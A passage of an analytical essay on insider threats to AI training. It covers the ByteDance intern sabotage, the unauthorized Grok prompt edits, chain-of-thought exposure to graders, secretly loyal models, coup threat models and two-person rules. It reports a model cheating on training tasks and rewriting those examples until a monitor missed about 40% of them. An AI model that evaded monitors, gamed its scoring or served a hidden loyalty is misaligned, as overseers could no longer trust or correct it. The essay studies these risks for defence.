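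The need-to-know principle was also unclear in the unit. Its leaders had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. This was good for morale, but it made an airman who asked about secret intelligence look keen rather than suspicious.

The unit also lacked potentially worrying information that investigators had found when they vetted Teixeira. Someone who knew about both his background and his note-taking would have had more reason to act. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Countering Insider Threats* observes that the US government keeps its vetting policies and offices mostly separate from those for insider threats. This separation probably makes it harder to combine such information.

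The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). But before the leak became public, a colleague who reported Teixeira risked ruining the career of someone who might only have been curious.

### Vetted colleagues and red flags

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, using cases from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and other organisations. They found that casinos and diamond mines expect some staff to steal, whereas organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite tend to assume that betrayal happens elsewhere. The FBI's long pursuit of the wrong man fits this pattern, because it kept looking at the CIA despite evidence that the spy might be one of its own agents.

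Passing a background check can encourage the same mistake. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Loyal people can also come under pressure that no check could predict. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast after holding the families of two bank managers hostage.

Bunn and Sagan's warning about red flags draws on the case of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years, he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors. The army kept two sets of files on each officer, and the local base destroyed the more detailed set when the officer moved. The evaluations that followed Hasan to his next post were all positive, partly because removing him would have been slow and unpleasant, and his colleagues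 knew that he would soon move to another post.

The FBI had also intercepted emails between Hasan and a foreign terrorist. Its San Diego office wanted an investigation, but the case belonged to Washington, where an official read Hasan's positive evaluations and decided that the emails were research. Each office wrongly believed that the other was monitoring any further emails. The official in Washington was right to check a second source, but the army had already removed the warning signs from the evaluations.

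People can ignore even an obvious alarm if there are too many false ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at a Tennessee site that stored enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them.

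Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which colleagues or supervisors had worried about 97% of the culprits beforehand. The figure is of limited use because it does not show how many honest employees also worried someone. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur, and that 10% of honest employees behave in a worrying way. Colleagues would then worry about roughly 1,000 honest people for every saboteur. Warnings still should not be ignored, but this suggests that a report should lead to a discreet check of the records before any penalty. Teixeira's colleagues might have said more if they had expected such a check.

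Their other lessons concern defences that are weaker than they appear. Insiders know the security measures and can plan around them, so an organisation should not depend on any single one. Staff bend rules that slow their work, especially ones they consider pointless. Resentful employees are more likely to do harm and less likely to report it. Managers also underestimate conspiracies. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, although about 10% of the crimes in one database of attacks on guarded sites involved such a group. In ACFE's fraud cases, the share was nearly half.

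### Secrets and tampering

Most of this experience concerns people who disclosed secrets, so it applies less well to people who alter things. The US defines its classification levels by the harm that disclosure would do, and need-to-know governs who may read a document, not who may change it.

Computer scientists ran into this difference when they tried to express the rules mathematically. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a system for the US Air Force with two main rules. Users could not read files above their clearance, and they could not write to files below it, since that might leak secrets. The rules still let a user with a low clearance write to more secret files that they could not read. Kenneth Biba pointed out that protecting data from corruption required roughly the opposite rules, so that less trusted users could not write to more trusted files. In 1987, David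 Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error than about preventing disclosure, and should rely on segregation of duties and on programs that allow only approved kinds of change.

Limiting who can read a program makes leaks less likely, but it also makes tampering harder to detect, because colleagues who cannot read the program cannot notice that someone has altered it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the program and a 5% chance of spotting a hostile change. With five readers, the chance of a leak is about 0.5%, and the chance that anyone spots the change is 23%. With 50 readers, those figures rise to about 5% and 92%. Detection may be less likely in practice because readers leave the checking to each other, but a rule that suits a secret document can still be a poor one for a program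 that people need to check.

Compartments offer some protection against tampering, because people cannot alter a system they cannot reach. Compartments can also shorten the list of suspects, though not always to one person. In 2014, someone with access to the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium wrecked a turbine by draining its oil, and investigators have never publicly identified the culprit.

That sabotage was at least obvious within hours. Leaks also tend to leave evidence outside the organisation, as when Teixeira's documents appeared online. Hanssen gave his secrets to a foreign intelligence service that kept files on him, and someone who knew what was in those files could expose him. An insider who steers an AI model for private ends may never need to give anything to anyone, and so may not leave this kind of evidence.

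## Have staff changed AI systems without colleagues noticing?

At least two AI companies, ByteDance and xAI, have publicly blamed a member of staff for changing an AI system without permission. Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies, the accused or their former colleagues, all of whom have an interest in how the events are described. Two accidental errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, which nobody was hiding, also give some idea of how long a change can last when nobody is looking for it.

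### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted hostile code in the AI training system of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that some posts put the damage at up to $10 million, and others said the intern had sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for interfering with the training of a model. According to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, it denied the $10 million figure and said its large language models were unaffected.

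ByteDance's own allegations were narrower than the rumours. It accused Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student and former intern, of tampering with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). The Reuters reporters Mo and Goh noted that suing an intern for so much is unusual. An unnamed ByteDance insider said the company sued because Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern (凤凰网科技, 2026, *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, on the Chinese news site ifeng).

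The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

By then Tian had given his own account in a podcast. He admitted stopping another intern's programs, but only by hand, about five times in ten days, and said he did it because that intern had been stopping other people's. A document by former colleagues, three of whom are named, describes about four months of interference. They say it began with a small research project and moved on to a larger one that was training a model to generate video. Tian has an obvious reason to understate the episode, and his former colleagues have some reason to exaggerate it, since they wrote partly to warn investors in his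 new company. ByteDance's dates imply that the interference lasted longer than Tian says but not as long as his former colleagues say.

According to the colleagues, the video project had frequent faults from May to July 2024, and the team kept debugging without finding the cause. Only a few of the many machines malfunctioned, and only intermittently, so the cause could have been the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. If training recovered after a fix, nobody could tell whether the fix was the reason. Wu (2024) relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that a machine-learning team at ByteDance could not find the cause either.

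On 30 July 2024, someone on the team found altered code on one machine by chance. According to the document, the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder the next day. If this is right, the team identified a suspect from the records within about a day once somebody thought to look. The FBI similarly failed to check Robert Hanssen's computer searches, which it could have read at any time.

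The document also says that Tian took part in the team's meetings about the faults, which matches one of the original rumours. Anyone in that position can hear which explanations colleagues are considering and suggest others.

The ByteDance case was sabotage, which should be easier to notice than steering a model. But faults in training jobs are so common that people who saw the damage still did not suspect a person. Someone steering a model would cause fewer faults, or none, so colleagues would have less reason to search the machines. However, ByteDance says the affected work was a research project, and a research group whose interns share machines may have looser controls than the team behind a company's main model.

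A second allegation in the document is closer to steering. The former colleagues say that Tian invited them to test a model that his project was supposedly training, and that they only worked out afterwards that it was a different model, which anyone could download. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this when 虎嗅网 published its article. If the allegation is true, the AI researchers trusted the model's label, much as GM's investigators trusted a part number.

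### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's *system prompt* is the written instructions the model receives before the user's question. Changing it takes minutes and does not alter the model's weights. In 2025, staff at Elon Musk's company xAI twice changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval.

The first change, in February, added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI let the public read the prompt, and users of the social network X spotted the new line. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Nolan describes the episode as brief but does not say when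 the employee made the change, so it is unclear how long the line was there before anyone noticed.

Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. This time users noticed the answers rather than the instruction, and they posted examples the same day. The next day, xAI announced that it had reversed an "unauthorized modification" and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

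After the first change, Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". The open prompt did let outsiders catch what xAI's staff had apparently missed, but only after the change had reached the public. Less than three months later, someone got past a review process meant to prevent such changes.

Both explanations come from xAI, which did not name either employee. A company has an interest in blaming one person, and the February instruction protected xAI's owner, Musk. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved, which may well be true, but an investigation by someone who did not work for Musk would settle the matter better.

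The February change may not count as misuse. Babuschkin said the employee thought it would help. The employee also put it where anyone could read it, so its success did not depend on concealment. The May change fits the definition better because someone bypassed the reviewers.

Both cases provide little evidence about how quickly people would notice a change made in training. A suspicious sentence in a prompt is easy to recognise and delete because a prompt is ordinary text, but training spreads its effects over billions of weights, so there is no such sentence to find. Grok's answers were also strange and public enough for thousands of people to notice them. If the May change had made Grok only slightly more favourable to one side of an argument, users might have taken much longer to notice.

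### Errors that nobody was hiding

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep a model's chain of thought out of its scoring, but both found they had failed to do so in part of their training.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error let the scoring code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

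Before training, Anthropic checked its *environments*, which are the practice tasks and the code that scores them. It looked for ways to earn a high score without doing the work, and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its scoring. It found and fixed many problems but missed some. Reviewers looking for faulty scoring would not necessarily check what else the scoring code could access.

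Anthropic also could not determine afterwards what the error had done, even though it had the data, the code and the model, and its staff had every reason to help. It considered it plausible that the exposure had affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that a separate mistake had also exposed the chain of thought in the training of Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Claude Opus 4, an even earlier model, also had its chain of thought exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

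Redwood Research also speculates about the cause, though it calls this wild speculation. Many groups may have been building environments in parallel, any of which could make the mistake, with nobody directly responsible for checking that they had all avoided it. That could explain why the mistake appeared in three unrelated kinds of task, but so could a single piece of shared code. Redwood Research thinks someone should have been able to notice the larger error with only a few hours of work, for example by reading a random sample of what the scoring code received.

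Redwood Research makes a fair point in Anthropic's defence. The company did not rely heavily on the chain of thought when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting it was not a top priority. Staff may check more carefully when more depends on the result. The errors are therefore better evidence about changes that nobody considers important than about changes to something a company watches closely. A person steering a model would presumably prefer to make changes of the first kind.

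OpenAI discovered its error by building a tool that automatically detects when a grader has seen the chain of thought, and running it over past training runs. The tool found such cases in the training of several models, including in about 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's findings before publication. OpenAI had already released the models by then.

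OpenAI then tested whether the exposure had mattered. Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well people could monitor the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. When OpenAI repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, that measure did not change. Redwood Research mostly accepted that the damage was probably slight, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

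General measures could still miss very rare effects. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers its score only when it does. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in every million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing any overall score. Redwood Research considers this unlikely, and OpenAI's staff said they agreed but could not share their reasons.

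Outsiders cannot easily rule it out, because 15 in a million could still be many attempts, depending on the scale of the training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Colleagues who saw only the overall scores would have the same difficulty ruling out a deliberate change that acted only in rare circumstances.

### Would a deliberate change last longer?

The cases differ most in how much other people could see.

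| Case | What people could see | Who found the cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training jobs that kept failing | Colleagues, by chance | Ten days to four months, depending on the account |
| Grok, February 2025 | The instruction itself | Users of X | Briefly; the start is unclear |
| Grok, May 2025 | Strange public answers | Users saw the answers; xAI traced the change | Users noticed the same day |
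| Anthropic's error | Nothing obvious in the model's behaviour | Anthropic | Through the training of three models |
| OpenAI's error | Nothing obvious in the model's behaviour | An automated detector | Until after the models' release |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the table can include only changes that were discovered. Still, the table's order makes sense. Strangers noticed odd public behaviour within hours, while two of the most capable AI companies did not notice errors in the scoring of their own models until after release.

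An honest error is easier to catch because the person who made it knows that part of the system best and wants it fixed. If a colleague asks about it, that person will check and probably report what they find. A malicious insider asked the same question will give a reassuring answer, as Kerviel did to the accountants at Société Générale. An honest error that went unnoticed could presumably have lasted longer if someone had been deflecting questions about it.

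An honest error may take only one step, while a deliberate change has to produce a particular result, which may take several steps and some testing. Each step gives colleagues another chance to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that colleagues have a 10% chance of noticing any one step. They would then have a 10% chance of discovering a one-step error and a 41% chance of discovering a five-step deliberate change, if the chances are independent. The insider would have to reduce the risk at each step to about 2% to bring the total down to 10%.

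Whether an insider could change an AI system unnoticed depends partly on how well they could disguise the change. Anthropic has tested a similar kind of disguise using an AI model. It took examples of its model cheating on training tasks, all of which its monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one attempt, the monitor flagged the cheating less often, but still often enough in every case for Anthropic to treat it as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the examples fell below that threshold.

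Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. That objection applies to a model in training, which has no access to the monitor's reasoning. But some employees presumably do have access, since somebody has to maintain the monitor and handle what it flags.

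## Could one person steer a frontier training run today?

To steer a model, an insider has to be able to make the change as well as get past a monitor, and everyone whose work the change touches has to help, stay silent or accept an innocent explanation. How much of this one person can manage depends on their position and on how ambitious the change is. A slight slant towards one company's products is much easier to achieve than a secret loyalty, which has to stay hidden through testing and then work as intended.

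### What each kind of insider could do

| Insider | What they can change alone | Whose help or silence they need | Who would normally see a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | A small part of the code, data or settings, subject to review | The reviewer who approves the change | Reviewers, the infrastructure team and evaluators |
| Research lead | What goes into a run, and which odd results the team follows up | The engineers who carry out the lead's instructions | Those engineers, other leads, and evaluators outside the lead's team |
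| Executive | Staffing, priorities and exceptions to controls, but usually little in the model itself | Engineers or AI agents to do the technical work, and security staff to accept the exceptions | Anyone who received an order, and the board if one of them tells it |

Banerjee and Aarne consider it moderately likely that insiders will try to tamper with a model. They think foreign states are more likely to try, partly because the threat of prosecution deters employees. They credit insiders with high technical ability, but consider each one limited to their own access and expertise.

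That limit matters most for a junior engineer. One small change in a very large project may do nothing, and later training by other teams may erase any effect it has. To find out whether the change worked, the engineer has to test the model, which creates more records. It is probably much easier for a junior engineer to damage a run, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did, than to steer it.

A research lead faces fewer obstacles. The lead understands the run well enough to know which changes would matter, and can tell other people to make them. The team is used to unexplained instructions. The people most likely to object are evaluators who report to someone else, but they can object only to what their tests reveal. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

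Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, identifies technical leads and senior executives as the company insiders best placed to plant a secret loyalty. Banerjee says both have direct access to the training systems and can bypass security and monitoring requirements. This is probably truer of some executives than others. A founder who still writes code has an engineer's access as well as an executive's authority, whereas a chief executive from a sales background would need someone else's help.

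Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because their temptation to subvert a model could grow suddenly. If a company made a leap in capability, its leaders might be able to use a subverted model to shape policy and public debate in their own interest. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the closest parallel to a steered model. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Engineers and managers knew about the software, but it stayed secret for years, until outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. So an executive who needs many helpers might not be exposed. But the Volkswagen staff were hiding something that helped their employer sell cars. Most lab staff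 would gain nothing from a model secretly loyal to one executive, and some would presumably find it alarming, so fewer might keep quiet.

### Why a secret loyalty needed many hands

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. One route begins inside an AI company, with a model that secretly serves someone. They think the model would most likely serve an executive, but it could also serve a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

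In April 2025 they judged that it would be "very difficult" to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. Developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. Work on that scale usually involves colleagues, or at least makes them wonder why someone is using so much time and computing power.

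Forethought expected both obstacles to shrink. A more capable model could hide a loyalty better. Detection methods would improve too, but an outside auditor might have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. Once AI systems could do the research themselves, an executive with exclusive access to them could use them to plant the loyalty without help from staff. If AI had also replaced the human developers, hardly anyone would be left to notice. The executive might need to succeed only once, since a secretly loyal model that helped build its successor could make the successor loyal too.

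Davidson made a related point about politics in Filan's August 2025 interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A leader who wants to dismantle a democracy's checks and balances needs help from many people, and so has to offer justifications they can accept. Sufficiently powerful AI could replace these helpers and remove the need to persuade them. Similarly, a company executive who wants engineers to do something odd has to give them a reason, and they may not believe it.

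The argument assumes that AI workers will do as they are told. Forethought gives a hypothetical example of how a company could end up with such workers without anyone plotting it. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions, but managers, who may have no hidden motive, successfully argue that this would harm productivity, so the system follows any legal instruction. Later, somebody tells it to put a secret loyalty into the next model, and it complies.

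No known case has followed this path, and Forethought stressed that the danger depended on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. There is some evidence about the simpler parts. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train demonstration versions of secret loyalties into models whose weights are public. It also mentions a frontier model already in use that systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour does not prove that anyone planted it, because training often has unintended effects.

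### The case that a person is easier to catch

In his post, Banerjee argues that companies can defend against secret loyalties more easily than against misaligned AI, which acquires harmful aims in training without anyone intending it. His main reason is that someone creates a secret loyalty deliberately, and that person leaves evidence and can be stopped.

Banerjee expects that an individual researcher would find it too hard to plant a secret loyalty without a great deal of help from AI. The insider would therefore have to give an automated researcher instructions in something close to ordinary language, with enough detail for it to act on. A company could look for those instructions in its chat logs without having to understand everything the AI did afterwards, which may become impossible as AI systems grow more capable.

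This argument works well for junior engineers, who normally cannot choose whether the company logs their conversations with AI. It is weaker for senior executives and technical leads, who worry Banerjee most, because if they can bypass monitoring, the log may not contain their orders. Somebody also has to read the log, and the FBI failed to read its record of Robert Hanssen's searches.

Banerjee also points out that few people are worth making a model loyal to. He counts roughly 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials in a handful of governments and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training systems would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority candidates. Testers could check for loyalty to each of them by name, whereas nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might be misaligned.

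An automated test could easily cover even 2,000 names. But an evaluation team may hesitate to test for loyalty to the lab's own chief executive, and a model that favours a product or a political cause might pass every test for loyalty to a person. A test can also miss a loyalty to someone on the list. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty and found that audits of behaviour alone rarely detected it, even when the auditors knew whom it favoured. Monitoring the training data worked better.

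Defenders also benefit because one insider is unlikely to have access to every AI company. If a government suspected one company's model, it could give the same work to models from several companies and look for discrepancies. Misaligned models, by contrast, might all fail in the same way, because every company faces the same technical problem. But models from different companies disagree for many innocent reasons, so investigators could only use a discrepancy to decide where to look. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, in which case the other companies' models might not be good enough to check its model's work.

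Catching an insider also does more lasting good than catching a misaligned model. The company can dismiss the person, prosecutors can charge them, and other AI companies can refuse to hire them, whereas misalignment could reappear in the next training run for the same reasons as before. But investigators have to trace the change to the right person, and someone must have the power to remove that person. A founder who controls the board is much harder to remove than an engineer. ACFE's fraud figures also suggest that organisations punish executives less reliably than other staff.

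Banerjee's last reason is that whoever works out how to plant a loyalty may also learn how to recognise one, so defenders could study the same process. He calls this a weak claim because it shows only that such a detection method is possible.

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* warns that misaligned AI may have superhuman abilities that its developers haven't discovered, perhaps including coordinating without communicating. Defenders have a much better idea of what a human spy can do, though that advantage shrinks if the spy can give orders to the same AI.

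Banerjee says that secret loyalties are easier to prevent than misalignment, but he is not confident that leading companies have the necessary monitoring, logging and security. He aims to make the attempt hard enough, and the punishment severe enough, that a rational insider would not try, even if success remained possible. This deterrent is weaker for an executive who expects to control the investigation.

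### How many people still see the work?

Forethought's 2025 judgement was based partly on how many people would have to help with the work or would at least see it. AI has since taken over much more of that work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

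The rate also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The monitoring figure matters here because an agent may now be doing the job of the witness who saw a small kink in a curve in the opening example.

OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). In September, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that a person had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

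Even so, the companies are handing over more than coding to AI. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents there now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The lab has not said how much of the budget they control. When agents order experiments themselves, staff have less reason to question an experiment that nobody remembers ordering.

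AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, and people review so few of those that they read roughly one in every one or two million transcripts overall.

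Companies have a strong incentive to go further. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing that wait speeds up the work, but it may also remove someone who would have looked at it. Pistillo and colleagues also report that leading companies expect to be able to run AI research without people by 2027 or 2028.

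None of these figures measures how many people could notice misuse. Google DeepMind's 88% shows how often a person was involved in a code change, but that person might be the insider. If every change involved exactly one person, the figure would be 100%, and there might still be no colleague who knew what the change was for. The two-person rule is meant to deal with this. OpenAI's figures have a similar limit, because someone who steps in to fix an agent's mistake may see only the part that went wrong.

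Judging from these figures, AI currently seems to help technically skilled insiders most, because someone has to understand and correct an agent's failures. A research lead can often do that alone, and so may already be able to replace several assistants with agents. An executive without technical skills would still have to call an engineer, who might ask what the task was for. The executives in Forethought's argument gain most later, when agents rarely need human correction.

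On this evidence, a research lead could plausibly give a model a modest slant today with little help, particularly if nobody outside the lead's team tested for it. One person working alone would find it much harder to plant a sophisticated secret loyalty in a leading model. They would need unusual skill and access, and could not be sure that colleagues or monitors had missed every trace. Planting such a loyalty alone is probably easier than it was in April 2025, but no public experiment has measured how much easier. Such an experiment would have to test a whole company's staff and controls as well as its model.

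### AI workers as witnesses

Replacing staff with AI systems does not necessarily make insider misuse harder to detect, because the AI systems may detect it too. In some ways they could be better at this than people.

AI agents usually work from written instructions, and a company can keep a full transcript of what they were told and what they did. When a manager asks an engineer for a favour in person, there may be no record except their memories. If GM's investigators had had a transcript, they could have checked the engineer's account of the ignition switch against it.

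An agent could also read much more than any employee has time to read. One agent with access to every team's logs could compare them each night and see all six traces in the opening example. It would avoid the trouble that groups of agents have in combining facts split among them.

Agents can also refuse. Forethought recommends that developers train research systems to refuse requests to plant a secret loyalty or bypass security. An agent has no salary or career to protect, unlike a human engineer, who may lose a job for refusing an order.

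But an agent can refuse only what it recognises as wrong. Many agents see one task and little of its background, so they may know less about its purpose than a junior engineer who talks with colleagues. Forethought points out that an AI system may also lack the context to judge whether an action breaks the law.

Whether a model refuses a request also depends on which version someone uses. Forethought notes that some staff at AI companies have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safety limits. It worries that executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, saying they need it to be productive or to reduce legal liability. Employees might find this hard to prevent. The leaders who decide how a company trains its models also ultimately decide what those models will refuse.

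Another problem is that many agents may be copies of the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of noticing and reporting a hostile change. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 88%. The company then replaces 16 of them with AI agents.

| How the 16 agents behave | Chance that someone reports the change |
|---|---|
| They never report anything | 34% |
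| They are as alert as people, but all notice or miss the same things | 41% |
| They are as alert as people, and each notices different things | 88% |

Sixteen identical agents add little more than one would. But a single monitor with an 81% chance of catching the change would bring the total back to 88%, even without any help from the 16. A company that automates its research can therefore maintain or even improve its chance of detection, but only if it builds a good monitor.

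The monitor itself may be untrustworthy. Redwood Research considers what happens to AI-powered security if the AI doing the guarding is scheming. A similar problem arises if an insider has already steered the model that a company uses to check its next one. A monitor from another developer would be less likely to have the same flaw, but the company would have to give a competitor's model access to its secrets.

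Finally, a warning has to reach someone who will act on it. Anthropic's staff read few of the transcripts that its monitors flag. Automated filters choose those few, so whoever controls the filters can influence which warnings staff see.

Who receives a warning matters most when it is about an executive. People who had left Theranos took what they knew to a journalist and a regulator, but an AI agent cannot resign and take its memories with it, and a company would be unlikely to let its agents contact a newspaper. If an agent reports a junior engineer to the security team, the team can investigate, but a chief executive who is reported may be able to end the investigation unless the report also goes to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

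## How well do two-person rules work?

The simplest safeguard against an insider acting alone is to require a second person's agreement. An engineer who wants to make a hostile change then needs either an accomplice or a reviewer who misses it. The rule protects a company only if the second person can recognise a bad change and feels free to refuse it. The armed forces use two-person rules around their most dangerous equipment, and those rules explicitly require the ability to recognise a wrong act.

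### Nuclear weapons and secret keys

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires anyone working on a nuclear weapon to be in a "no-lone zone", where at least two authorised people must be present. Both must have passed a special vetting programme and a course in nuclear safety, and must know the task well enough to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". If one does something wrong, the other must stop it immediately and report it.

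The Air Force also restricts who may pair with whom. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, so at least one member has always passed the full check. The staff who control entry to a zone cannot serve as the second person for someone inside it. An unqualified visitor needs two escorts, because a single escort would be the only person there able to recognise a mistake. Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing.

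Where possible, the equipment enforces the rule. According to *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, American missile silos have two launch keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. *Two-Person Integrity* describes a similar arrangement for cryptographic keys, the secret values used to encrypt and decrypt military messages. Staff keep them in containers with two combination locks, and nobody may have both combinations.

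Two locks ensure that two people are present, but not that the second one pays attention. In nuclear maintenance, paying attention is at least useful, because the work follows a written procedure and a trained colleague can see a departure from it. Research code changes daily and often does something nobody has tried before, so a reviewer has to work out both what a change will do and whether its author should be making it.

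### The NSA after Snowden

System administrators keep an organisation's computers running, so they can often read far more than their own work requires. Edward Snowden was an administrator working for the National Security Agency as a contractor in Hawaii when he took the documents he gave to journalists in 2013. The Department of Defense Inspector General put the number of documents taken at about 1.5 million.

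The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person rule. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, said this came too late. He also recalled the earlier case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption secrets to the Soviet Union.

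Staffing was an immediate difficulty. Alexander said the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix and that some small ones had only one administrator, according to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*. He had told Congress a month earlier that the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, The Washington Times (2013) reported. If both figures are right, most sites could not have had a dedicated administrator.

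The rule was one of 40 security measures that the NSA adopted after the leak. In June 2015 the agency told Congress it had completed 34 of them. The Inspector General then examined seven that mattered most for people with privileged access, and reported in August 2016 that the agency had effectively implemented two and partly implemented two others, including two-person access to server rooms. The auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited.

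The NSA had also promised to reduce the number of people with privileged access. It could not show how many there had been, because officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had. The number rose after the agency started counting properly. A senior official told the auditors that the NSA had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks. The agency replied that it had faced an emergency and that its progress was "a good news story". But Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's own inspector general was still finding data centres without proper two-person controls.

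The NSA had a strong motive to enforce its two-person rule, and its director had ordered it to, but there were still gaps six years later. So when an AI company announces a two-person rule, outsiders should ask how often its staff follow it. A locked room would also do little to protect a training run, because engineers control the run over a network. The company's software would have to block a change until a second person had approved it.

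### Where a training run could use a second person

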